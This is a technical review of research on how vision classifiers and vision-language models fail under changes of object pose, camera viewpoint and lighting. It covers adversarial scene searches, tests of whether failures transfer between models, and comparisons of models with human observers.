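The 3 percent figure depends on the range of poses that the researchers allowed. They varied the object's depth over 28 units, while the upright views in their check came from distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, and most correct answers came from the near end of the range. If they had sampled only the nearer half, and that half contained all the correct answers, the median would have doubled to about 6 percent, which is still very poor. Some of the random renders must also be unfair views, such as a distant object seen from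 directly below. Alcorn and colleagues show misclassified renders of objects that people can easily recognize, but they do not report how many of the millions of renders are like this.

Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems by starting from 100 correctly classified poses of each object. They redrew one of the six pose numbers at a time, 100 times each. For the typical object, a new pitch caused a failure in 83 percent of cases, a new roll or depth in 81 percent, and a new yaw in 69 percent. Moving the object sideways caused a failure in 42 percent. The smallest rotation that caused a failure was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, far too small to make most objects unrecognizable.

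### Following a gradient

Random sampling makes no use of earlier results. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of the settings raises the loss fastest, and by the chain rule it has two factors:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂w)

Here w is the list of scene parameters and x is the image. Standard neural network software computes the first factor, but the second requires a differentiable renderer. An ordinary renderer gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle. When the mug moves sideways, a pixel beside it stays the colour of the wall until the mug's edge reaches it, then jumps to the colour of the mug. The slope of the pixel's colour is zero before and after the jump and undefined at it. The differentiable renderer that Alcorn and colleagues tried replaces the jump with a gradual blend. This gives a usable slope, but the images look worse and take several orders of magnitude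 longer to render.

Finite differences are a way to estimate the gradient with any renderer. The program changes one parameter slightly in both directions and compares the losses:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

This takes two renders per parameter at every step, which is affordable for the six numbers of a pose.

Alcorn and colleagues compared the methods on targeted searches, using each object's 50 most common wrong labels as targets. Every search started from a promising random pose and ran for 100 iterations. In the median case, random search reached the target in 78 percent of trials, finite differences in 92 percent and the differentiable renderer in 32 percent. The researchers note that the differentiable renderer's result is not directly comparable because the two renderers differed in lighting and detail. Finite differences also used more renders than random search. Each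 angle was described by its sine and cosine, which makes nine parameters and 18 renders per step, or 1,800 renders over 100 steps, while random search tries one new pose per iteration. Some of the 14-point advantage of finite differences may therefore come from the extra renders.

### Why scenes are harder to attack than pixels

A colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 values, and an attack on pixels can change each one in whichever direction most increases the network's error. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues let an attack change only 14 numbers, five for the light and three each for the object's position, rotation and colour. Each of these numbers affects many pixels at once, so a change that helps the attack in one part of the image may hinder it in another.

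They rendered the images in Blender and estimated gradients by finite differences. Pixel attacks succeeded against AlexNet on 99 of 102 images and against ResNet-34 on all 102. Scene attacks with the same number of steps succeeded against AlexNet on 14 images and against ResNet-34 on 6.

Their experiment with a differentiable renderer appears to contradict this. The table gives the percentage of 233 images on which each kind of attack succeeded.

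| What the attack could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Direction of the surface at each point | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Surface, lighting and material together | 94.4 | 94.9 |

The high rate in the last row depends on changing the surface directions. This renderer stores a separate direction for each pixel, so changing them is nearly the same as changing pixels, and moving a rigid object would not have that effect. The much lower rates for lighting and material are better evidence about real scenes.

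Zeng and colleagues' scene attacks succeeded on 14 of 102 images, whereas almost any random pose defeated Inception-v3. The main reason for the difference is the permitted range of changes. Zeng and colleagues penalized visible changes to the image and started from the two images in each category that the networks classified most confidently. Scene attacks are much harder under those conditions than when the object can turn freely. The researchers acknowledge that a better search might also have found more failures.

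In one of their examples, rotating an object had little effect on its own, but adding the same rotation to a change of colour caused a drop of 26 percent. Sampling one factor at a time misses this kind of interaction.

### Failures inside the training range

Evolutionary search needs no gradient. Madan and colleagues use a standard version, CMA-ES, in their method CMA-Search. CMA-Search starts from the settings of a correctly classified render and draws a batch of new settings from a normal distribution centred on them. It renders each one and ranks them by the network's confidence in the correct label. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the settings with the lowest confidence, stretches the distribution in the directions where it found them, and draws the next batch from the result. The search ends when the network misclassifies a render, or after 15 rounds.

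They chose this method because gradient descent through a differentiable renderer worked poorly in their scenes, consistent with what Alcorn and colleagues found. CMA-Search works with as few as three parameters, such as the camera's position alone.

Every network trained on about half a million renders from known ranges of the camera and lamp parameters. Small camera movements turned 71 percent of a ResNet-18's correct answers into errors. Changing only the light did so for 42 percent, with an average change of 6.52 percent of the range. Because the search stops at the first error it finds, even smaller changes may also cause errors.

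The next table gives the results for all seven networks. The last column is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of images for which the camera search found no failure. This extends the earlier estimate for the ResNet-18 to the other six networks.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Failure found by moving the camera (%) | Failure found by changing the light (%) | Correct and not broken by the camera search (%) |
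|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 25 | 38 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 36 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 | 22 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 55 | 9 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 | 9 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 65 | 9 |

The first two networks are designed to be less sensitive to shifts of the image, but this only partly protected them against camera movements. The last three are transformers, and they did worst. However, they also had the lowest ordinary accuracy, and across the table, networks that make more errors on random renders have failures closer to their correct answers. This fits the earlier idea of an error set, where a larger set tends to lie nearer to any given input. The transformers' results are therefore weak evidence that transformers as such are less robust. Each rate also comes from 20 images with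 ten repeats, so a difference of a few points between two networks could be chance.

These failures differ from the misclassification of a flipped school bus. When Alcorn and colleagues searched ImageNet for photographs resembling their adversarial poses, they found none of the same object in a similar pose, so a lack of examples is a natural explanation for those errors. Madan and colleagues, however, drew training and test settings from the same ranges and rendered 1,000 images of each training object. A camera position where the model failed was as likely to occur in training as a nearby one where it succeeded. Adding unusual poses to the training set would not directly fix these failures, because the poses that cause them are not unusual.

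Their explanation is that a network's learned boundary between categories deviates slightly from the true one, and that with many parameters most inputs lie close to some part of that boundary. They tested this on two artificial sets of random points in separate boxes. Networks with over 99 percent accuracy still had errors close to nearly every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the required number of points by almost 100, and in 500 dimensions even ten million were not enough. The random starting weights also mattered, since retraining one robust network from new ones raised the search's success rate from about 0.1 to 0.99.

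This explanation is less certain for the renders. A ResNet-18 that gets a quarter of random renders wrong hasn't mastered its training range, so many of the nearby failures could be ordinary underperformance. Every object also had the same plain material, which removed the textures that networks often rely on. The finding that familiar settings contain many failures is solid for these networks, but a network with 99 percent accuracy on such renders would test the theory better.

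### Searching for a region of bad viewpoints

When researchers test real objects, they cannot put a camera in exactly the position that a search found, and the digital copy of an object never matches it perfectly. Either mismatch may make a failure confined to a single precise viewpoint disappear.

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) deals with both by searching for a distribution of viewpoints. In simplified form, it looks for the distribution q that maximizes

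E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(q)

where v is a viewpoint drawn from q and E is the average over such draws. H is the entropy of q, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets how much that counts. Without the entropy term, q could shrink to a single point. With it, the search favours a region in which the model fails from many neighbouring viewpoints, and such failures are more likely to survive a small error in the camera's position.

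ViewFool represents each object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on photographs of the object from many sides. For any point in space and any viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density, which a program combines along each line of sight to render a new view. A NeRF can therefore represent an object that has no hand-made 3D mesh. But a standard NeRF, like a scanned model, keeps the shadows and highlights of the original photographs, so it suits a search over viewpoints but not over lights. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* used a differentiable renderer to search over lights.

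A ResNet-50 that recognized a traffic light with 98 percent confidence from an ordinary viewpoint classified it as a canoe from an adversarial one, and it classified a street sign as a cinema. The group's test set, ImageNet-V, collects images from such viewpoints so that others can test a classifier without running the search themselves.

ViewFool uses a single Gaussian distribution, which has only one peak. If a model fails on a chair both from below and from behind, the search tends to settle on one of the two regions. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) makes this criticism and adds that the method is slow. A successor, GMVFool, uses a mixture of Gaussians. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used it to build the test set ImageNet-V+ in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*.

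### Searching from one photograph

AdvDreamer, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one photograph of an object, whereas a NeRF requires many. It cuts the object out of the photograph and fills in the background behind it. A reconstruction network then estimates the object's 3D shape so that the program can rotate, shift and resize it. A diffusion model puts the result back into the scene with suitable shadows. Six numbers describe each change, and CMA-ES searches over them. A search takes about 17 minutes per photograph on one consumer graphics card.

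The search could exploit errors in the generated images, so Ruan and colleagues trained a second network to score how natural each image looks. They trained it on 120,000 examples that GPT-4o had rated and volunteers had checked. In every round, the search picks the ten candidates that match the correct label least well, then keeps the five that the network scores as most natural. The network raised the average realism of the final images from 1.60 to 2.52 on a five-point scale, which is still a middling score.

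One of its targets, OpenCLIP, classified 98 percent of the original photographs correctly. Random 3D changes alone reduced this to 62.6 percent. Accuracy was 54.0 percent on samples from the region the search found and 18.0 percent at the setting in its centre. Nearly half of the 80-point loss therefore occurs without any search. Some of that loss may come from flaws in the reconstruction, because every changed image passes through the same generative steps.

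The large difference between the centre and the rest of the region suggests that the worst failures occur in a fairly narrow range of poses. A test with 12 real objects supports this. After the search found poses that reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 100 percent to zero, Ruan and colleagues filmed the objects in the same poses. The model classified 51.3 percent of the frames correctly. The physical failures are genuine, since these frames contain no generated content. But the researchers did not film the objects in random poses, so the test can't show how much worse the searched poses are than other unusual ones.

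MM3DTBench contains 215 images, drawn from the generated images and physical copies, with questions about each. Of the 13 vision-language models tested, GPT-4o, CogVLM and InternVL did best, while most of the others scored below 50 percent, including Claude 3 at 30 percent. All of these models are at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to the vision-language models of 2026.

### Testing other models on the failures

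Once a search has found failures of one model, researchers often try the same images on others. If model B also fails on the failures of model A, the failures are said to transfer. The transfer rate means little without B's failure rate on random settings from the same range, so a more useful measure is

extra failures = P(B fails, given that A fails) − P(B fails)

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 percent confidence. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of these poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 percent. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67 percent of random poses, only about 0.2 points fewer, so its high failure rate was almost certain whether or not errors transferred from Inception-v3. The wrong labels are more informative, because AlexNet repeated Inception-v3's label in 10.1 percent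 of its errors and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7 percent, which is probably far more than chance would produce among 1,000 categories.

They also tried the poses on YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, using the 13 objects that it recognized well in upright views. It failed on 75.5 percent of them. On poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, it failed on only 19 percent. The two models clearly find many of the same poses hard. Without results for random poses, though, we can't tell how much the selection by Inception-v3 added. The average also hides large differences, since YOLOv3 recognized the school bus in 0.3 percent of the adversarial poses and the jeans in 70 percent. (Its training data had no category for jeans, so "person" counted as correct.)

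AdvDreamer provides better evidence because it ran the search against two models and tested each on the results from the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the setting at the centre of each region.

| Model tested | Original photographs | Random 3D changes | Found by attacking OpenCLIP | Found by attacking BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97.7 | 62.6 | 18.0 | 34.7 |
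| BLIP | 82.7 | 56.0 | 30.7 | 17.3 |
| SigLIP | 95.3 | not reported | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| ALBEF | 65.0 | not reported | 27.7 | 25.7 |

Failures transferred between the two models here. OpenCLIP scored 28 points lower on images found by attacking BLIP than on randomly changed images, and BLIP scored 25 points lower on those found by attacking OpenCLIP. Either poses that are hard for all models or badly generated images would produce this result.

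The table also shows selection bias directly. Each of the two attacked models scored 13 to 17 points lower on the images selected against it than on those selected against the other, which is enough to reverse their order. Among the seven models in the full comparison, OpenCLIP came last on the images selected against it and tied for first on those selected against BLIP. A leaderboard based on either set alone would have been badly misleading about these two models. The comparison between SigLIP and ALBEF, which the search did not attack, hardly depends on which set is used.

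Searching for poses and lights that cause failures makes less difference when the model tested is less similar to the one attacked. GPT-4o answered 75.4 percent of questions about the original photographs correctly and 56.3 percent after random 3D changes, a loss of 19 points. On images found by attacking a CLIP encoder, it scored 50.3 percent, another 6 points lower.

Scores on a fixed set like ImageNet-V or MM3DTBench therefore underestimate average-case accuracy, because the set leaves out most of the settings that models handle well. They also overestimate a new model's worst-case accuracy on the same objects, because the new model may have failures that no search against an older one would find. A builder can make such a set more informative by including random settings from the same range, searching against several models and recording which model each image was selected against. Readers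 could then exclude the images selected against a model when they compare it with others. Estimating a new model's worst-case accuracy requires running the search again on that model.

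## Results for pose and viewpoint

A search finds the poses in which a model does worst. Abbas and Deny (2022) instead tested how models cope with unusual poses in general. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, they rotated objects through a fixed series of angles and tested 38 image classifiers on the same renders.

### ObjectPose

Their test set, ObjectPose, contains 17 objects from ImageNet's categories, mostly vehicles and furniture. Each object starts upright and turns through a full circle in steps of two degrees, which takes 180 images. With three rotations and three backgrounds per object, the total is

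17 × 180 × 3 × 3 = 27,540

Of these, 1,683 show the object within 10 degrees of upright and serve as the baseline. The other 25,857 show unusual poses. The three rotations are not always yaw, pitch and roll. Turning a garbage truck about its vertical axis keeps it on its wheels, which is a normal pose, so Abbas and Deny pitched the truck once and rolled it twice from different starting positions.

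They started with about 30 objects and kept only those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly in more than 90 percent of the near-upright renders, so flawed 3D objects are unlikely to have caused the failures.

Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network pretrained on 300 million roughly labelled photographs, had the smallest drop. The drops across networks are serious but well short of the near-total failure that Alcorn and colleagues found with random poses. One likely reason is that ObjectPose turns an object about one axis at a time and keeps it in the centre of the frame, at a distance chosen by hand.

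All the networks did worst when the object had turned by 90 degrees out of the picture plane. A quarter-turn can point a long object straight at the camera and hide most of its shape, while a half-turn often brings back much of the original outline, upside down or mirrored. Some errors in such poses are understandable. EfficientNet-L2 mistook the hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when its head was out of sight, as a person would. Others are harder to excuse, such as classifying a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp.

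In ObjectPose, rotations in the picture plane hurt the performance of most networks nearly as much as rotations in depth. The difference was much larger in COVAR, but its planar rotations stop at 45 degrees, while those in ObjectPose cover the full 360 degrees and include upside-down trucks.

The background affected strong and weak networks differently. When an object was rotated in the picture plane, weaker networks did better with an upright background, while the best did better when the background rotated with the object. Replacing the background with plain grey hurt most networks but helped the best. Abbas and Deny conclude that weaker networks rely on cues from an upright background, while stronger ones are confused by a mismatch between object and background, such as an overturned truck on an upright street.

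They then combined changes, using grey backgrounds throughout. Rotating an object about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When the objects also appeared at smaller sizes, the best network got 75 percent right. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when rotated and shrunk) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when shrunk)

If the rule holds for other changes too, a model that handles each of ten changes 95 percent of the time will handle all ten together only 60 percent of the time. The rule may even overestimate performance, since a new pose and a new context together lowered the ResNet-50's performance on OOD-CV by more than the sum of the separate losses.

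### Frames from videos of real objects

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. They took about 10,000 frames from ten categories, including benches, toasters and bananas, and left out objects that did not fit ImageNet's definition of the category. The baseline was a set of ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same categories, mostly showing canonical views. On average, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Four networks, including two versions of CLIP, did about equally well on both sets.

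The gap is much smaller than the 29.5 points on ObjectPose, mainly because the range of poses is smaller. Someone who films a bench while walking around it shows it from every side but never upside down. The categories also differ, and a banana or a head of broccoli probably looks more similar from different sides than a forklift does.

The 5.2 points are also a rough estimate. ImageNet-V2 has about ten photographs per category, so the baseline comes from only about 100 pictures. An accuracy of 75 percent on 100 pictures has a standard error of 4.3 points, and averaging over 38 networks barely reduces this error because they were all tested on the same pictures. The true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. The two sets also show different objects, filmed or photographed by different people, so viewpoint may not account for the whole gap. The networks' accuracy fell 10.4 points from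 ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, even though nobody had changed the viewpoint on purpose.

### Training-set size

Results on ObjectPose varied more clearly with the amount of training data than with the networks' architecture or training method. Networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs clustered at the bottom. Those pretrained on a larger version with 14 million did better, and the best were the Noisy Student networks and SWAG, a family pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, were an exception and did worse than others with that much data, perhaps because they had not been trained further on ImageNet's categories. Adding "upside-down" or "rotated" as a possible description of the object in CLIP's text prompt helped slightly.

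More training data was not enough by itself to produce the best results. An EfficientNet with 66 million parameters, trained on the same data and with the same method as the winning EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million, did no better than many networks pretrained on 14 million pictures. SWAG was trained on 12 times as many pictures as EfficientNet-L2 and had up to 645 million parameters, but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny point out that the Noisy Student networks trained on rotated and sheared copies of their pictures, while SWAG used only crops and flips.

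They compared finished networks, which differ in many ways at once, so they could not measure the effect of data alone. A larger collection also has more variety. A set of 300 million photographs probably includes many overturned trucks, and the benefit could come from those photographs rather than from the size of the collection.

### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of data variety and data quantity in a controlled experiment. They rendered Biased-Cars, a dataset of 15,000 street scenes showing five car models. They divided the camera's azimuth, which covers a quarter-circle, into five ranges of 18 degrees, giving 25 combinations of car model and viewpoint. Lighting, car colour, background and clutter also vary.

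The researchers reserved five combinations of car and viewpoint for testing, chosen so that each car and each viewpoint appeared in exactly one of them. They trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20 combinations but always on the same number of images. If that number were 4,000, a network would train on 10 combinations with 400 images each or 20 with 200 each.

The networks trained on more combinations of category and viewpoint did substantially better on the five unseen combinations. They did somewhat worse on new images of the combinations they had seen, since they had fewer training examples of each. The pattern was the same for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, which covered six categories and six viewing directions. The researchers also ruled out the simpler explanation that extra combinations help only because they bring the training angles closer to the tested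 ones.

A network can therefore learn something about how a Ford Thunderbird looks from the side by seeing other cars from the side. This makes it more plausible that variety explains part of the advantage of very large photograph collections. But every viewpoint in the test had appeared in training with some other car, so the experiment did not cover views that are unusual for all categories, such as vehicles lying on their roofs. Such views make up much of ObjectPose.

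The networks had to name both the car and the viewpoint, and the main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies. A network with 90 percent on cars and 40 percent on viewpoints would score

√(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60

so an increase in the score could come from either task. The two tasks also interfered with each other. Two separate networks, one for each task, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network whose layers served both, although the single network was marginally better on familiar ones.

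To explain this, Madan and colleagues examined individual units in the networks. A useful unit for recognizing the Thunderbird responds more to that car than to others, and responds about equally from every side. They measured the first property, selectivity, as

S = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred car and b its average activity for the rest. The second, invariance, is

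I = 1 − (highest activity for the preferred car − lowest activity for it)

with the highest and lowest taken over viewpoints. Their combined score is √(S·I). A unit with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, whose activity for its preferred car ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, has S = 0.6 and I = 0.8, for a combined score of 0.69. Other units prefer a viewpoint and respond equally to every car. Networks with higher scores of this kind did better on unseen combinations. That is a correlation, and both could result from better training, but it does fit the advantage of separate networks, because no unit can be indifferent to viewpoint and selective for it at the same time.

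### People and models on the same images

Neither of these studies tested people, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from views that are hard for anyone. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues tested people and models in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each upright and in 180 random rotations, and had EfficientNet-L2 classify the rotated images. For each object, they kept the upright image and one rotated image that the model classified correctly. They also kept one that it misclassified, except for six objects that it recognized in every rotation. This gave 147 images, 96 of them rotated.

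For every image, people and models chose between the correct label and one wrong label. The wrong label was usually EfficientNet-L2's second guess or, if the model had misclassified the image, its first guess. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of coloured noise followed, to interrupt further processing, and then the two labels appeared. Later, people saw the images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

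| Who answered | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
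| GPT-4 Vision | 100.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

People with enough time recognized nearly everything in the rotated views, so the views were a fair test. The classifiers' score of 67 percent is low, given that guessing would score 50 percent. A classifier that recognized only a third of the items and guessed on the rest would also score 67 percent.

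The choice of images was biased against the classifiers, since EfficientNet-L2 had failed on almost half of the rotated ones and similar networks tend to fail on the same images. On the half that EfficientNet-L2 had classified correctly, the five other networks averaged 80 percent, while people with no time limit were still close to 100 percent. This is good evidence for a real difference, because that half was biased in the networks' favour. The wrong labels may still have put the networks at a disadvantage, because a label such as "matchstick" for a stretcher would mislead only something that makes the same mistakes as EfficientNet-L2.

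The two Gemini models came within about two points of people. Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations. A vision-language model can use both labels while processing the picture, as people could in the untimed test. Gemini's training data may also have included more pictures of rotated objects, or even of these objects, which were available online. Google has published too little about the training to decide between these explanations. On the images that EfficientNet-L2 got wrong, a small change in the question lowered Gemini's score from 95 to 91 percent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78 percent, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

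All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with vision-language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest published result is COVAR's for SigLIP 2, on generated views. Newer models may well match Gemini 1.5. If they do, a test with two answer options would barely distinguish them, and a repeat would work better if models had to name the object without a list of labels.

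### What the human results imply about mechanism

The experiment shows that people need time to recognize objects in unusual poses. The clearest evidence is the difference of almost 19 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because only the duration changed. The further gain in the untimed test is harder to interpret because, besides having more time, people saw the labels from the start, saw no noise and had already seen the same image.

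How the brain uses the time is uncertain. It may gather more evidence from a noisy signal. It may also use recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Previous studies place the start of this feedback at around 80 milliseconds, which would fit an improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. People may also move their eyes across the object or use other parts of the brain, but these processes probably begin too late to explain that improvement.

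The classifiers process every image in a fixed number of steps, so more viewing time cannot improve their scores. People who see an image for only 40 milliseconds score close to the classifiers, at 69.8 and 67.1 percent. These results might suggest that the classifiers fail because they lack recurrence, and that people who see an image so briefly process it much as a classifier does, but they are not enough to establish either conclusion.

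Ollikka and colleagues tested the second idea by comparing errors. Two observers with accuracies p and q would agree on whether an image is easy or hard in a share

e = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

of cases by chance alone, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. If they actually agree in a share o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Two observers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 58 percent of images by chance. If they agree on 79 percent, κ is 0.5. The classifiers were significantly more consistent with one another than with people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. People did about equally well on the images that EfficientNet-L2 got right and the ones it got wrong, while the five classifiers' accuracy fell from 80 percent on the first group to 54 percent on the second.

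So the classifiers are a poor model of hurried human vision on these images, though the size of the mismatch is less certain. Selecting images that one network got wrong makes other networks look more alike, because those images tend to be hard for all of them. People's errors were also less predictable than the networks', and random errors limit how closely people can agree with networks or with each other. A fairer test would use randomly chosen poses and compare the agreement between people and networks with the agreement among people.

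The researchers suggest that people given little time rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. In one example, many people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks recognized the jellyfish, perhaps from the pattern on its body. But these are selected examples, and the researchers say a proper test would have to change texture and structure separately.

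The results also do not show that a network needs recurrence to handle unusual poses. The study did not test whether adding recurrence to a network improves accuracy, and the smaller drop for EfficientNet-L2 on ObjectPose suggests that data and training can achieve a good deal without it.

### Image encoders as the camera moves

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested seven image encoders on real photographs of objects in 15 categories, such as sofas, sinks and toy dragons. They sorted the photographs by how far the camera had turned from the first frame of each video. If the matrix M describes the rotation from the first camera direction to the current one, the angle is

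θ = arccos[(trace(M) − 1) / 2]

where the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. They then chose one photograph of each object near 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees.

The task was to segment each picture into background and the 15 categories. The researchers used the encoders without training them for this task. They stored each encoder's descriptions of small image patches from some angles, together with the correct labels. For each patch of a picture from another angle, they looked up the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels into a prediction. The score for a category is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The table gives the average over all categories. The stored pictures come from 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees in the easy version and only from 0 degrees in the extreme version.

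| Encoder | Easy | Extreme | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 0.036 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 0.096 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 0.035 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.054 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.205 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 0.147 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 0.083 |

DINOv3 scored highest in both versions. It lost 4 percent of its easy score in the harder version, and DINOv2 lost about as little, while CLIP lost 7 percent and SigLIP 2 lost 15 percent. SigLIP 2 also scored worst in the easy version, so its low scores come more from a general weakness at this task than from the change in viewpoint. Lilova and colleagues suggest that the DINO encoders are more stable because their training rewards similar descriptions of different crops and distortions of one picture. But the encoders also differ in their training data and other details, so the cause is uncertain.

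The researchers also looked for a breaking point, which they defined as a drop between consecutive angles of at least 10 percent of the score at 0 degrees. Only TIPS had one, at 30 degrees. The other encoders declined gradually, with the steepest losses over the first few steps. This is compatible with the sudden failures that Alcorn and colleagues found after rotations of 8 to 10 degrees, because if each object fails abruptly but at a different angle, the average over many objects still falls smoothly.

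These results measure how well models match parts of objects between views, which doesn't translate directly into how often a model names an object correctly. The angles are relative to the first frame of a video, which may not be a canonical view, and none exceeds 90 degrees.

### Recognizing an object and naming the view

A model that recognizes a mug from every side has to ignore the mug's pose when it chooses a label, but it has to output the pose when the task is to estimate how far the mug has turned. Under Achille and Soatto's definition, pose is the nuisance in the first task and the label in the second. A model can be excellent at one task and poor at the other, so a low score for naming views is not evidence that the model fails to recognize turned objects.

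Most recent work on vision-language models and 3D rotation concerns the second task. For their benchmark, OR-Bench, Wang and colleagues photographed products on a turntable every five degrees and asked eight kinds of question about the images. The table compares people with GPT-5.4 on six of the eight. GPT-5.4 had the best average of the twelve models tested.

| Question | GPT-5.4 (%) | People (%) |
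|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Which picture shows the front, back, left or right? | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Is the rotation small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Which picture shows the object after a given rotation? | 37.5 | 87.2 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 34.6 | 56.5 |

Random guessing would score 33 percent on the third and fourth questions and 11 percent on the last. The high score on the first question may be less impressive than it seems, because each product has only one photograph per angle. A pair with no rotation is presumably the same photograph twice, so a model only has to notice whether the two pictures differ.

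Three open models that the researchers examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees as the exact angle in at least 92 percent of cases, even without the pictures. People's errors were mostly small, such as 45 degrees instead of 30. A simple linear classifier, trained on the internal values from which a model produces its answer, was clearly better than the model itself at telling small, medium and large rotations apart, so the three models had more information about the angle than they used. When Wang and colleagues extracted such information from a model and gave it back as text, the average score over all eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points.

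Smaller tests of recent models gave similar results. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the direction and size of 15-degree rotations, and the model was right for only one direction. When an object had turned downwards, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. Recent models are also unreliable at identifying rotations in the picture plane. In a set of 50 photographs from *RotBench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified all three rotations (90, 180 and 270 degrees) for only five photographs, and both failed on all three for only four. For the other 41, whether the answer was correct depended on the model or the angle.

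*4MT-VLM* (2026) instead tests whether models can identify a place after the camera has moved. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31 percent of the time when it moved by 45 degrees or more, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the researchers increased the typical distance to the nearest wrong option from 6.8 to 31.4 metres, Luna's score rose to 55 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39 to 85 percent. Unlike naming a mug, telling similar places apart requires keeping track of a spatial layout.

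Training can considerably improve how well models name views. *Ultimate3D* tests whether models can identify which of eight directions an object faces, whether the camera is level with it, above or below, and whether the shot is close, medium or long. Open models fine-tuned on images from the project beat commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, by a reported average of 29.7 percent. Some of that lead may come from familiarity with the test, because the same process generated the training and test images. Also, only the fine-tuned models had examples showing whether "left" meant the viewer's left or the object's own.

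## Results for lighting, and how it compares with pose

Most studies test either pose or lighting, each on its own models and images, so their results can't show which reduces performance more. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, varied pose and the colour of the light on the same objects, along with position, size and background.

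### Five factors on the same objects

They took 50 objects from each of 54 categories in 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models, and placed them in front of photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. Pose, position, size and the hue of a spotlight each took 101 evenly spaced values, and there were 25 backgrounds. Changing one factor at a time gives

2,700 × (4 × 101 + 25) ≈ 1.16 million images

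and changing factors in pairs or all together brings the total to about 7 million.

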